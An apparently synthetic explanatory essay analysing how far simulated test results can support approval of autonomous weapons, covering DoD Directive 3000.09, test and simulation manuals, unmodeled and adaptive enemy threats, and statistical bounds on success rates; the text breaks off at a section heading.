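# Adaptive Adversaries and Unmodeled Threats: How Far Simulation Can Certify Autonomous Weapons

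## What simulation credit is and what the rules say about adversaries

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces test such weapons before fielding them, partly on ranges with real hardware and partly in computer simulations. A simulated enemy has only the radars, jammers and tactics that the simulation's builders knew about and had time to program, and a real enemy has good reason to look for something they left out. It is therefore unclear how far officials can rely on simulated results when they approve an autonomous weapon.

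Simulation credit is the weight given to simulated results, in place of live results, when deciding whether to certify or field a system. A ceiling is a limit on that weight that more runs of the same simulation cannot raise. A threat model is the part of a simulation that represents an enemy system, including its signals and tactics. A modeled threat is one that the simulation used for certification can represent and has run. An unmodeled threat is one that troops meet in combat but the simulation did not represent, whether because nobody knew of it, the enemy hid it, the builders left it out or someone invented it later. A countermeasure is anything an enemy does to make a weapon fail, such as jamming, decoys, camouflage or deception. Many countermeasures belong to electronic warfare, the use of radio and radar signals to jam, deceive or locate an opponent, and the defense against such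 use. An adaptive adversary is an enemy who observes a weapon and changes equipment or tactics to defeat it.

### The weapon, its approval and its tests

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The definition above comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. Under this definition, a system that lets an operator override it is still autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further input after activation. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A munition that an operator sends against one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that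 searches for any tank of that model is autonomous, even if the two share an airframe and a seeker.

The closest thing the directive has to a certificate is a senior review, in which two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against incoming attacks, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. "Certification" is used here as shorthand for such approvals and the purchasing decisions around them. The directive's testing requirements apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those that skip the review.

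Engineers and program staff run developmental tests while they are still building a weapon, to find out whether its components, and later the whole system, meet their specifications. Operational tests check whether ordinary troops can do a job with the weapon in conditions resembling war. The Department of Defense governs them through DoD Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which requires a production-representative or fielding-representative system, realistic combat conditions and typical military users. Each military department has an independent operational test agency that reports to the head of its service. The contractor's employees may take part only as far as they would in a real deployment, which keeps the people who built the system from helping it pass. The opposing side may follow a script, or it may choose its own tactics,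 which is called free play. When testers cannot obtain the enemy's actual equipment, they use a stand-in, called a surrogate.

Live fire testing is a related branch with its own rules. Testers attack the system with real threats or accredited surrogates to learn what it can survive. They also use the weapon on realistic targets to see what it can destroy. Cyberattacks and electromagnetic interference count as attacks too.

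Both branches rest on live data, which the instruction defines as any data collected on physical systems, in tests, training, experiments or combat. Testers cannot collect everything they need that way, so the instruction has a category called "runs and results for record" for simulated results that evaluators use in lieu of operational or live fire test data. A run for record can take the place of a flight test in the evaluation, and a decision to buy or field the weapon can rest on it. Simulated sorties that an engineer runs to tune a guidance system receive no simulation credit.

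The definition is a little awkward because, in a single sentence, simulated results both replace test data and "augment" live data. The natural reading is that simulation may fill gaps in the live data, but some live data must exist.

### Why testers simulate at all

Some of the reasons for using simulation are practical. Department of Defense (DoD) Manual 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), allows it where a live test would be too large or too dangerous, where real forces are not available to fill out the battlefield, and where evaluators want more kinds of engagement than live tests can cover. Its companion for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), adds conditions that are infrequent as well as dangerous. Under DoD Instruction 5000.98, the Secretary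 of Defense can waive a live fire test of the complete, combat-loaded system if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but the substitute must draw on a mix of evidence that includes accredited simulation. The simulation manual also lists the absence of actual threats and targets as a reason, for both operational and live fire testing. Unlike the other reasons, this one means that programs rely on simulated enemies where they have the least enemy equipment to check the simulation against.

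### How a simulation earns accreditation

Verification checks that a simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation checks how closely it matches the real world for a stated use. Accreditation is the official decision that testers may use it for that purpose. Under the Department of Defense's simulation manual, the operational test agency makes this decision for operational tests, and a simulation manager, who is responsible for developing and maintaining the model, handles verification and validation.

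The test agency starts from the simulation's intended use and writes an accreditation plan with criteria for acceptance, including how much uncertainty in the results it will tolerate. It accredits the simulation only for a particular evaluation in a particular "domain or region of the operational envelope", the envelope being the whole set of conditions in which the weapon is supposed to work. If a program wants to reuse an older, already validated model, the model needs a new review for the new purpose.

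The validation plan must list the factors that testers will vary in the model and in the live trials, which for a guided weapon might be distance, weather and jammer power. The plan must also describe any fixed conditions or missing parameters that could significantly influence the results. The manual's stated reason is that a simulation may be valid under some conditions and not others. This passage is the closest the manual comes to a rule on unmodeled threats, but it covers only omissions that somebody has noticed. A builder can disclose a known jammer that the team had no time to program, but not one that nobody has heard of.

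The simulation must then be compared with live data. The plan names response variables, the measured quantities that should match between the model and reality, such as miss distance or the range at which a sensor detects a vehicle. Test teams collect live data under the same conditions as the simulated ones. Data used to create, fit or train a simulation may not be used to validate it. The amount of live data must be calculated beforehand, for example with a power analysis, which estimates the smallest sample needed to detect an effect of a given size. Comparison starts with components and works up to the whole system. After each live test, the manager corrects the model and makes new predictions.

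Live data will not cover everything, so a good part of the procedure concerns extrapolation, which means using a model beyond the conditions in which anyone has checked it. Testers should plan live trials to keep extrapolation small. Where no live data exist for a quantitative comparison, they must find out by other means what the simulation can offer, if anything. They can test how sensitive the results are to each input, compare the model with a more detailed one, or ask experts to review it. They can also break the model into parts and validate each part with its connections. In some cases, physical laws can justify applying a result from one area of the operating space to another.

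The most important of these provisions for simulation credit covers cases where testers have no live data. They must discuss the simulated results in the context of their limitations, and in some instances "the absence of live data may prevent the accreditation" of the simulation for that part of the operating space. The rules therefore already contain something like a local ceiling on simulation credit. How firm it is depends on the accreditation authority's judgment, because the wording is "may" and the rules give no threshold or list of instances. For programs under central oversight, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently reviews the validation reports, but can also approve a waiver that lets a program run its simulation for record before accreditation.

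The manual also has little on enemy behavior as distinct from enemy hardware. It lists threat models among the simulations its general procedure covers, but it has no separate procedure for validating the tactics in those models. The word "adversary" occurs once, in a rule on keeping validation reports that reveal a weakness away from unauthorized readers. Physical law can help a tester extend a model of radar propagation from one distance to another, but it is much less clear what would help extend a model of an air defense crew's decisions.

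The last step is to quantify uncertainty, which the manual divides into two types. Statistical uncertainty comes from random effects, and more samples reduce it. Non-statistical (or systematic) uncertainty comes from unknown but constant errors and is "independent of the number of samples". Validation reports must give quantitative estimates of both.

Suppose a simulated weapon succeeds in 90 percent of its runs. After 100 runs, the standard error, the usual measure of random scatter in an estimate, is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 100, or 3 percentage points. After 10,000 runs, it is 0.3 points. Now suppose the enemy has a jammer that the simulation lacks, and the true success rate in combat is 70 percent. The estimate is about 20 points too high after 100 runs or 10,000, because extra runs reduce random scatter but don't correct for the missing jammer.

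An adaptive enemy does not fit the manual's category perfectly, because the manual treats systematic error as constant, while the error such an enemy causes can grow from month to month as tactics change. The manual's account of uncertainty also concerns agreement between the simulation and "physical phenomena", which suits a missile's flight path better than an opponent's choices. The manual requires a number for systematic uncertainty even where live comparison is impossible, but the methods it offers are rough estimation and Monte Carlo simulation, which means running a model many times with randomly varied inputs. Varying a model's existing inputs will not reveal a missing one. It is possible to estimate roughly the harm from a threat nobody has thought of, but the estimate would be a judgment about how often such threats turn up, which the simulation cannot supply.

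### The adversary clause in Directive 3000.09

The simulation manual applies to American weapons in general. The requirement that an autonomous weapon work against an enemy who adapts comes from Directive 3000.09. Its first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required rigorous verification, validation and realistic testing, along with training and doctrine, to "ensure" that the weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries." The 2023 version has the same sentence, except that it replaces "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence" and adds that the adversaries are "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures."

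No tester could have met the 2012 standard, taken literally, because no finite series of trials, live or simulated, can ensure that a weapon will work against an enemy who is free to try something new. A single successful new tactic would prove the assurance false. Evidence can meet a standard of sufficient confidence. This standard also suits simulation better, because a simulated result can raise confidence without settling the matter, and evaluators can combine it with live results. But the directive does not specify a confidence level or how much of the confidence may come from simulation, so two test agencies could apply it to the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions.

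The phrase about countermeasures limits what testers have to consider. Take a munition that finds vehicles by their heat. Under the old wording, a critic could object that the testers had not tried an exotic cloak that hides a tank's heat completely. Under the new wording, the testers can reply that no army could make such a cloak and fit it to its tanks. That reply would not work for a heated decoy made of plywood and a stove, because it is cheap enough for anyone.

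It is hard to decide who judges whether a countermeasure is "realistic and practicable", and as of what date. On one reading, the phrase covers the countermeasures that intelligence analysts expect at the time of the test. A simulation could in principle include all of those, and a program that had run them could claim to have met the clause. On the other reading, the phrase covers whatever a real enemy could do, including things nobody on the test team has thought of. If an enemy improvises a countermeasure next year from shop-bought parts, it was already practicable when the test took place. No one can claim that a simulation or a live test covers every countermeasure of this kind.

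The text of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive leans slightly towards the wider reading. Its glossary defines neither "adaptive adversary" nor "practicable", but the directive uses the word "expected" elsewhere to refer to forecasts. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if, among other things, its "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those of the version that officials approved. The adversary clause omits "expected". The glossary's definition of failure also includes jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy countermeasures and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". This argument assumes that the drafters chose their words consistently, which drafters often fail to do.

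The 2023 directive is inconsistent about the standard. Its policy section uses the softer "sufficient confidence", but Section 3, which sets out the testing and is the section testers work from, keeps the older wording. It opens with the purpose "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, and it omits the phrase about countermeasures. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told reporters at its release that it was "not a major policy change", according to the trade outlet Breaking Defense, and described its aim as clearer language. If that was the aim, the drafters may have seen "sufficient confidence" as a more honest name for what testers had been providing since 2012, which would also fit with "ensure" remaining in Section 3.

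The general test rules, by contrast, rely on what the intelligence agencies expect. The Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.98 requires operational tests to include the full spectrum of relevant threats "expected within the program's life cycle", and planners must use the agencies' latest knowledge. A test agency that follows this instruction will build its threat list from intelligence forecasts, so even a long, current list may include only threats that somebody expects. The instruction provides follow-on operational tests for threats that emerge later, and the directive adds monitoring after fielding.

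For weapons that change after their initial operational test, the 2012 directive called for automated regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to see whether an update has broken anything. The 2023 directive names modeling and simulation as an example of the automated tools that testers will use whenever feasible. The stated purpose is to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded, which is a narrower task than showing that the updated weapon can beat a new countermeasure.

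A newer version may have replaced this wording. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the secretary of defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) describes the memorandum as an order to speed up the adoption of AI across the national security agencies, with reliability and robustness under one of its four headings. The update was still pending on July 24, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain, and the deadline passed on September 3. Public debate about the update has focused on the definition of an autonomous weapon and on human judgment, which is also the theme of the provisions that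 the Senate Armed Services Committee put into its draft defense bill in June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A revision could leave the adversary clause as it is, resolve the conflict between "ensure" and "sufficient confidence", or drop the clause, so the comparison above applies only to the 2012 and 2023 texts.

### What the manual for AI and autonomy adds

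Both manuals took effect on December 9, 2024. The one for AI-enabled and autonomous systems draws part of its authority from Directive 3000.09, so a new directive could bring changes there too, and anyone who relies on either manual should check for amendments. (Readers who follow the references in Instruction 5000.98 will look for the AI manual under the wrong number, 5000.97.)

The Department of Defense's AI manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples paired with the right answers, as an image classifier does from labeled pictures of vehicles. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and reward), generative AI, or "other advanced types of AI". The department intends to extend it when test procedures for these methods mature. The general instruction and the simulation manual still cover a weapon that learned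 its maneuvers by reinforcement learning, but its testers have no procedures written for that kind of learning.

For systems within its scope, the manual relies heavily on live-virtual-constructive environments, which combine real people operating real equipment, real people operating simulators, and simulated people operating simulated equipment. For example, a few real drones can fly alongside a hundred simulated ones. The manual directs testers to use these environments to explore failures safely. When testers validate one, they must focus on how faithfully it represents the performance of the American system and "environmental considerations". The manual does not name the enemy as a focus of this validation. The environment arguably includes the enemy, because the parent instruction defines a "contested environment" by enemy activity, but the same instruction elsewhere lists threats,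 targets and environment as separate items. Threat models must still go through the simulation manual's procedure, so the gap is one of emphasis, but the emphasis is odd for weapons that must function against adaptive adversaries.

The AI manual deals most directly with a hostile opponent in live fire testing. There testers must include counter-AI techniques, along with data poisoning (tampering with the data that developers use to train or test a model), interrogation (querying a system to draw information out of it), evasion (deceiving it into wrong results) and extraction (retrieving information from data). This requirement applies to the evaluation of survivability and lethality, whereas testing of the AI model itself only "may include" evaluation in the presence of adversarial attacks. Each technique also has many forms, so a weapon that resists twenty forms of evasion in testing may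 still be deceived by another.

The manual's other safeguard is an independent test dataset, which testers withhold from the developers and which shares no items with the training data. This partly resembles a blind trial, in which an independent team chooses a threat and keeps it from the developers. The dataset must contain out-of-distribution samples, meaning inputs unlike those in the training data, to show whether the model copes with diverse and changing conditions. It must also use pre-existing scenarios, such as defense planning scenarios. A sample can therefore be unlike anything in the training data and still belong to a scenario that military planners wrote years earlier, about an enemy they already had in mind. Good results on such data are evidence that the model can handle things its developers did not show it, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a threat the planners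 also missed. The manual lists expanding this dataset over time among the things that testing of the model "may include", so testers can add such a threat once someone has encountered it, but the manual does not require them to.

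## The case that unmodeled threats cap simulation credit

Testers can simulate a threat only after someone has discovered it, described it and built a model of it. Those who would cap simulation credit argue that an enemy can evade each of these steps, and that running the simulation more often will not reveal the threats it left out. The argument applies even when every model is accurate and the validation follows the manual exactly, because the enemy can still use a threat that the simulation doesn't include.

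### How a threat reaches a simulation

Before American testers can simulate an enemy's new jammer, an intelligence service has to notice it and learn how it works. Recordings of its signals help, but the best source is a specimen. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) and the Defense Intelligence Agency set up the Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA) in 2000. TETRA gives collectors a ranked list of the foreign equipment that testers want. The fiscal year 2026 list has 50 priorities, according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, which covers fiscal year 2025. Testers can use a specimen in a test, or engineers can take it apart and copy it as hardware or software. Without a specimen, modelers work from the intelligence TETRA supplies on the threat's characteristics.

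Analysts next add the jammer to an official threat assessment. A large program has its own, the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, and the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) describes how it is produced. A steering group of program staff, testers and intelligence analysts identifies the weapon's critical components and functions and the threats to them. An intelligence production center writes the report, and for some of the largest programs the Defense Intelligence Agency validates it. The group also reviews the program's critical intelligence parameters, which are levels of enemy capability at which the weapon may no longer do its job. A certain jammer power could be one. If the enemy passes that level, the program may have to revise its requirements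 or upgrade the weapon. The guidebook advises programs to consider future as well as current threats when they set these levels, but someone still has to identify which quantity to watch.

Many weapons have no VOLT. The Pentagon requires one for major acquisitions and for programs under DOT&E oversight, and other programs can have one if the intelligence agencies are able to produce it. Otherwise, a program's own analysts can write a paper from finished intelligence, open sources and unfinished reporting, without formal validation. The guidebook describes such papers as often "preferable to no threat Intel at all". That is true, but it is a weak reason to base a model on them when the model will help decide whether a weapon passes. A small autonomous drone that a service buys in a hurry could easily lack a VOLT.

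Engineers then turn the assessment into a model. In fiscal year 2025, TETRA finished 10 models of radio-frequency threats and 10 of infrared and electro-optical threats, along with more than 50 detailed "closed-loop" models, in which the simulated threat reacts to the weapon. It also worked on models of AI-driven jammers and radars. Validation comes next, and DOT&E reports that TETRA supported 14 validation efforts that year.

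A test planner still has to put the jammer into a scenario, deciding how many trucks carry it, where they park, when their crews switch it on and what the crews do if it doesn't work. Two planners with the same validated model can write an easy fight or a hard one. Most of the difference will lie in the crews' behavior, and the Department of Defense's simulation manual has no separate procedure for validating that behavior.

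TETRA's database holds over 2,000 threat representations, targets, simulations and pieces of foreign equipment, and covers about 3,380 threats. Several of the 2,000 items may represent the same threat, and some are targets, so the ratio of the two numbers, about 60 percent, doesn't measure how much of what an enemy has testers can represent. The 3,380 also includes only threats that somebody has identified, so it doesn't show how many unknown ones there are.

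### How a threat stays out

In the simplest case, nobody on the testing side knows the threat exists. DRDO, India's defense research organization, blames poor electronic intelligence before the 1973 Middle East war for the Israeli Air Force's lack of preparation against Arab air defenses. More and better intelligence collection would reduce such surprises, and a program can at least ask for it.

Intelligence collection helps less against an enemy whose equipment is well known to analysts but whose best settings are secret. Armed forces call these settings wartime reserve modes, an official term in *JP 3-13.1*, the American joint publication on electronic warfare. A radar crew might train for years on one set of frequencies and pulse patterns and reserve another for war, and a jammer crew might do the same with a waveform. The settings are valuable only while the other side is unaware of them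 or misunderstands them, because an opponent who learned of them early could prepare a counter. The owner therefore has a strong reason not to transmit them until the fighting starts.

This makes validation difficult. Modelers check a simulated radar against recordings of the real one, and in peacetime the enemy decides what there is to record. The model can match every intercepted signal and still be wrong about how the radar will behave on the first day of the war. Even having one of the radars may not reveal its wartime settings if the enemy loads them separately. Modelers can rule out some settings, because an antenna and amplifier built for one band will not transmit well far outside it, and they can run the weapon against settings that the hardware would allow. Testing against these guesses is better than not testing at all, but it is hard to say how much credit a pass should earn.

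A team may leave a known threat out of a simulation because it lacks the money to build the model, the data to validate it or the computing time to run it. TETRA's list of 50 priorities implies a longer list of equipment that testers want but may not get. In 2025 the Army was preparing to test an autonomous transport vehicle that navigates partly by lidar, which measures distance with laser light. TETRA worked with a Pentagon center that specializes in countermeasures, and the center found that it could imitate an enemy who degrades the lidar with lasers. If no test organization had owned suitable lasers, the test could have left out a well-known and plausible threat. Builders can at least disclose such omissions, as the simulation manual requires.

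Finally, the enemy may invent the countermeasure after seeing the weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With Waveforms and Wits* describes an example from the duels between surface-to-air missile batteries and the Wild Weasels, American aircrews who hunted the batteries' radars. The Weasels listened for a signal that the radar gave off when a launch was imminent. The missile crews learned to send the signal without launching. They also learned to fire in the aircraft's general direction and switch on the tracking radar only at the last moment, to correct the missile's course. Neither trick required new equipment, so an analyst with a complete inventory of enemy radars and a flawless engineering model of each one could have missed both.

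### Why an enemy is unlike the weather

Testers have never been able to try everything, but they have good methods for handling untested conditions when those conditions are natural. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a new car tire, which nobody can test on every combination of surface, temperature, moisture and curve. Engineers know which of these factors matter and what values they can take, and they have a good idea from physics of how the tire's grip changes between those values, so they can test a few well-chosen combinations and infer the rest. The branch of statistics that does this, design of experiments, works when there are not too many important factors, testers know what they are, performance changes smoothly between the tested points, and testers know in advance where it might change abruptly.

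Tate and Sparrow of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, argue that autonomous systems will generally not meet all of these conditions, because nobody has an engineering theory of autonomy like the one for tires. They are thinking mainly of the software. An adaptive enemy is a second reason, which would hold even with a perfect theory of the software. Fog is equally common whether or not a new seeker can see through it, but if a cheap decoy fools the seeker, the enemy will build more decoys. Testers can estimate from records how often a weapon will meet fog, whereas the frequency of decoys depends partly on how well the weapon copes with them.

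A good test campaign can push the enemy towards threats it didn't cover. Suppose developers find in simulation that three kinds of jamming defeat their weapon, and they fix all three. An enemy who tries those three and fails will try something else. The weapon is better than before, but the simulated success rate now measures performance against tactics that the enemy has a reason to give up. Weather doesn't respond to fixes, so a developer who fixes the three worst weather conditions can expect to meet them about as often as the records suggest and get the full benefit.

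A countermeasure that has not yet been invented differs in kind from one that is hidden or neglected. A spy could in principle discover a secret radar mode that exists at the time of certification, but no one can collect intelligence on a tactic that an enemy will devise only later, after watching the weapon fail in a particular way. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, suggests that testing may have to move away from fixed, well-defined lists of exploits. It advises testers to measure how fast an enemy can find a new exploit and how fast the weapon's own side can answer it.

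The argument holds even if the enemy only sometimes succeeds in countering the weapon. He has to notice that it has a weakness, which is difficult if the weapon destroys the witnesses, and then he has to afford a countermeasure and teach it to his troops. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons allows for these limits with the phrase "realistic and practicable countermeasures".

### What autonomy adds

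All of this applies to crewed aircraft as well. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives an early and detailed argument that autonomy makes the problem worse. Writing at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre examined the danger of weapons attacking the wrong targets and recommended keeping people and machines working together wherever possible. He did not propose a ceiling on simulation credit, but his reasons also support one.

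One reason is that no human is there to improvise. Scharre calls autonomous systems brittle, meaning that they may do very well under the conditions their programmers anticipated and fail badly outside them. He retells an incident from the 1999 air war over Kosovo, when the crew of an American F-15E was steering a bomb by its camera towards the reported position of a radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple, so the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The officer could recognize a church even though no one had planned for one at those coordinates. An autonomous weapon would have needed a rule or training that covered the case.

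Scharre also compares two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM, a missile that a person launches at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and picks its own target. He uses the comparison to show that the same seeker fault can do more damage in the Harpy. A decoy transmitter also has hours to mislead the Harpy, compared with minutes for the HARM, and the Harpy covers far more ground. A weapon that searches for longer will probably meet more things that its simulation left out.

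The other main reason is that every copy of an autonomous weapon runs the same software, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. People in the same situation do different things, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake. Suppose 100 drones meet a new kind of decoy and each has an 80 percent chance of ignoring it. If the drones fail independently, about 80 will get past the decoy, and almost certainly at least 60 will. If their shared software makes them all succeed or fail together, there is an 80 percent chance that all 100 will get past it and a 20 percent chance that none will. The average success rate is 80 percent in both cases, so a certificate that gives only the average would be the same for both. A commander about to stake an offensive on the drones would want to know which case applies.

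Scharre points out that an enemy who can predict what an autonomous system will do can trick it into misbehaving, which he calls behavioral hacking. A trick that works on one human crew may fail on the next, but because the machines share the same software, it should keep working on them until someone changes that software.

A further problem, which Scharre does not dwell on, is that developers often train autonomous systems in simulation as well as testing them there. An undated article from DSIAC, a Pentagon information center, explains that real-world training is expensive and notes that systems trained in simulation are vulnerable in situations they have not encountered. It adds that modelers often cannot represent an adversary precisely. If developers and testers draw on the same library of threat models, a threat missing from the library will be missing from both the weapon's training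 and its tests, and good test results will not reveal the gap. Porter and colleagues similarly warn that a decision system can over-optimize for one task, performing better on it but worse when the task changes. They also point out that if testers cannot see how a system reaches its decisions, they cannot infer from the scenarios they ran how it will behave in others.

The argument about autonomy has weaknesses. Human operators also improvise badly. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after an operator accepted the system's mistaken identification and approved the shot, and Scharre cites an Army investigation that criticized Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". Thousands of operators who have taken the same course and trust the same display are not as independent as his argument suggests. Autonomy also removes a weakness, because a drone that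 needs a person's approval for each attack needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. If the surprise is a better way of jamming control signals, an autonomous drone may be the only kind that still works. So autonomy probably makes the effect of a surprise more uniform across a fleet, and it removes one means of recovery, but an autonomous weapon will not necessarily do worse against every surprise.

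### The bound

Some simple mathematics shows what the objection implies for a simulated success rate. All the values below are illustrative.

Consider the worst case first. Let s(t) be the weapon's chance of success against threat t, let M be the set of modeled threats, and let T be the set of all threats that the weapon could realistically meet. If every threat in M is realistic, M is part of T, and therefore

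minimum of s(t) over T ≤ minimum of s(t) over M.

The worst case in simulation is an upper bound on the real worst case. Suppose a munition succeeds against three modeled jammers in 97, 94 and 88 percent of runs, so its simulated worst case is 88 percent. A fourth jammer that the simulation lacks might lower the worst case to 30 percent or leave it unchanged, but it cannot raise it.

A failure in simulation is more informative than a pass. If the munition loses to a modeled jammer that the enemy has, its worst case in combat is at least that bad, whatever else the enemy may own. An official can therefore rely more on simulated results when rejecting a weapon, or sending it back for repair, than when approving it. This assumes the model of the jammer is accurate. If the model gives the jammer more power than its generator could supply, good weapons will fail the test.

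The worst case would be the only figure that mattered if the enemy always used his best countermeasure. Real enemies often lack the knowledge or the equipment to do so, and requirements often take the form of an average success rate, so the average needs a bound as well. Let p be the weapon's success rate against modeled threats, u the share of engagements in which it meets an unmodeled threat, and q its unknown success rate in those engagements. Overall success S is then

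S = p(1 − u) + qu.

The simulation provides an estimate of p and no information about q. Since q must lie somewhere between 0 and 1,

p(1 − u) ≤ S ≤ p(1 − u) + u.

The upper and lower bounds on overall success differ by exactly u. With p = 0.95 and u = 0.20, overall success lies between 0.76 and 0.96. The 95 percent margin of sampling error on p is about ±0.014 after 1,000 runs and about ±0.0004 after 1,000,000. With this error included, the range is 0.75 to 0.97 after 1,000 runs and 0.76 to 0.96 after 1,000,000, so the extra 999,000 runs barely narrow it.

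The economist Charles Manski developed the general theory of such bounds, which he calls partial identification. In a standard example, 20 percent of the people sampled in a survey do not answer. The share of the whole sample that holds a given opinion could then lie anywhere in a 20-point range, and a larger survey with the same nonresponse rate would have the same problem. Manski advises reporting the range that the data support and then saying which further assumption would narrow it. Many analysts instead assume that the people who did not answer resemble those who did. An official who reads "95 percent" in a simulation report and takes it as a forecast for combat is making the equivalent assumption, perhaps without noticing, that q equals p.

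Suppose the requirement is a success rate of 0.90. In the example above, the weapon meets it only if q is at least 0.70, and even a million simulated runs would not show whether it is. If the official wants a guarantee and assumes the worst, q = 0, then p(1 − u) must be at least 0.90, so u can be at most 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5 percent. Improving the weapon against modeled threats can raise that limit only to 10 percent, because even if the weapon never lost to one of them (p = 1), the guaranteed success rate would be 1 − u. Simulated results alone therefore cannot guarantee an overall success rate above 1 − u, however many runs there are and however well the weapon performs in them.

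### Where the argument is weakest

Nobody can measure u in advance. An analyst who assumes 2 percent will pass the weapon in the example and one who assumes 20 percent will not, but neither can support that assumption with data from the simulation. If officials treat u as completely unknown, the bound runs from 0 to 1, and by that standard no army could have approved a rifle. A standard that rules out every weapon can't help officials choose between them, so those who want a ceiling need an independent reason, most naturally from the record of past wars, to think that u is large enough to matter.

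Supporters of a cap can reply that the program should bear the burden of proof. Tate and Sparrow take a similar position on catastrophic failures. They write that risk management in defense programs usually concentrates on identified risks with a probability of roughly 5 percent or more. For a complex autonomous system, they expect the program to have to show that the catastrophic risks it has not identified are extremely rare, and to persuade people outside the program office. This seems like the right thing to want to know, but it is much less clear what evidence could show it. A standard with "multiple zeros in the probability" may also suit the risk of a massacre better than the risk that a drone misses a tank.

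The term u is also harder to define than the formula suggests. No real jammer matches its model perfectly. If a jammer counts as "unmodeled" when its power is slightly higher than the model's, then u is close to 1, but q is close to p, since the weapon will usually cope with a small difference. If only wholly new kinds of threat count, u is much smaller and q probably much lower. Overall success is the same under either definition. An analyst must use the same definition for both terms, because taking u from a broad definition and q from a narrow one would make almost any weapon look hopeless. The analyst must also fix the definition before anyone looks at the results.

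Then there is q = 0. This assumes that every unmodeled threat defeats the weapon every time, which is surely too pessimistic. Inventions fail in the enemy's army as they do elsewhere, and many countermeasures only shorten a sensor's range or spoil some of the shots. For the example with p = 0.95 and a requirement of 0.90, the largest tolerable u is 0.05/(0.95 − q) as long as q is below 0.90. It rises quickly as q improves:

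| Success against unmodeled threats (q) | Largest tolerable share of engagements (u) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 7% |
| 0.50 | 11% |
| 0.80 | 33% |
| 0.90 or more | any share |

A weapon that degrades gently can thus tolerate many surprises, and a program that could show this would have a good answer to the objection. The evidence would have to come from trials against threats the developers had not seen, since more runs against familiar threats provide no information about q.

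The table treats u and q as independent, but with an adaptive enemy they are not. Troops drop countermeasures that fail and copy ones that work, so over time u rises and q falls. Averaging over everything the enemy has tried would overestimate q, because the enemy will stop using the countermeasures that failed. How far u and q shift before the weapon's own side responds depends on how quickly that side can make updates. Assuming that q is 0 is still too pessimistic for the first week of a war, but a value that was realistic then may be too optimistic by the sixth month.

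The objection also applies to fewer claims than the phrase "cap simulation credit" may suggest. A program might seek credit for the claim that its drone stays stable in a crosswind. The engineers know which factors matter, physics connects the tested conditions to the untested ones, and an enemy cannot change the density of the air. For this claim u is close to zero, and simulation may deserve a great deal of credit once live flights have confirmed the model. The same is true of claims about fuel consumption, or about navigation without interference. The objection does apply to navigation under jamming, and to the claim that the drone will find and destroy air defense radars whose crews are trying to stop it. A single figure for the whole weapon would give too little simulation credit to the first group of claims or too much to the second.

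The ceiling on simulation credit can apply to safety claims as well as to claims about effectiveness. Simulation mostly does well on flight safety, but the claim that a weapon will not attack friendly troops is also a safety claim, and Scharre expects enemies to have strong incentives to make it false, by hacking the software or by feeding the weapon inputs that lead it to pick the wrong target. To decide whether the ceiling applies to a claim, an official has to ask whether an enemy would gain by making it false and whether the enemy could do so.

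## The reply that live tests miss the same threats

Defenders of simulation can accept the bound and reply that it applies to all testing before combat. A live test also contains only the threats that somebody anticipated, could afford to build and had permission to use. If American intelligence has never heard of a jammer, it will be missing from the test range as well as from the simulator. On this view, the bound is no reason to trust a simulated result less than a live one, and replacing simulated runs with flights would cost more and still leave the same threats untested.

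The way the Pentagon organizes its threat work supports this reply. According to DOT&E, TETRA leads the validation and certification of physical surrogates as well as digital ones. A truck that imitates an enemy radar and a software model of the same radar can therefore rest on the same intelligence, and an error in that intelligence will affect both. Like a simulation, a live test estimates p but provides no information about q, the success rate against threats it leaves out. The share of engagements with such threats, u, may still differ between live tests and simulations, and it isn't obvious which has the larger share.

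### Why ranges lack the threats

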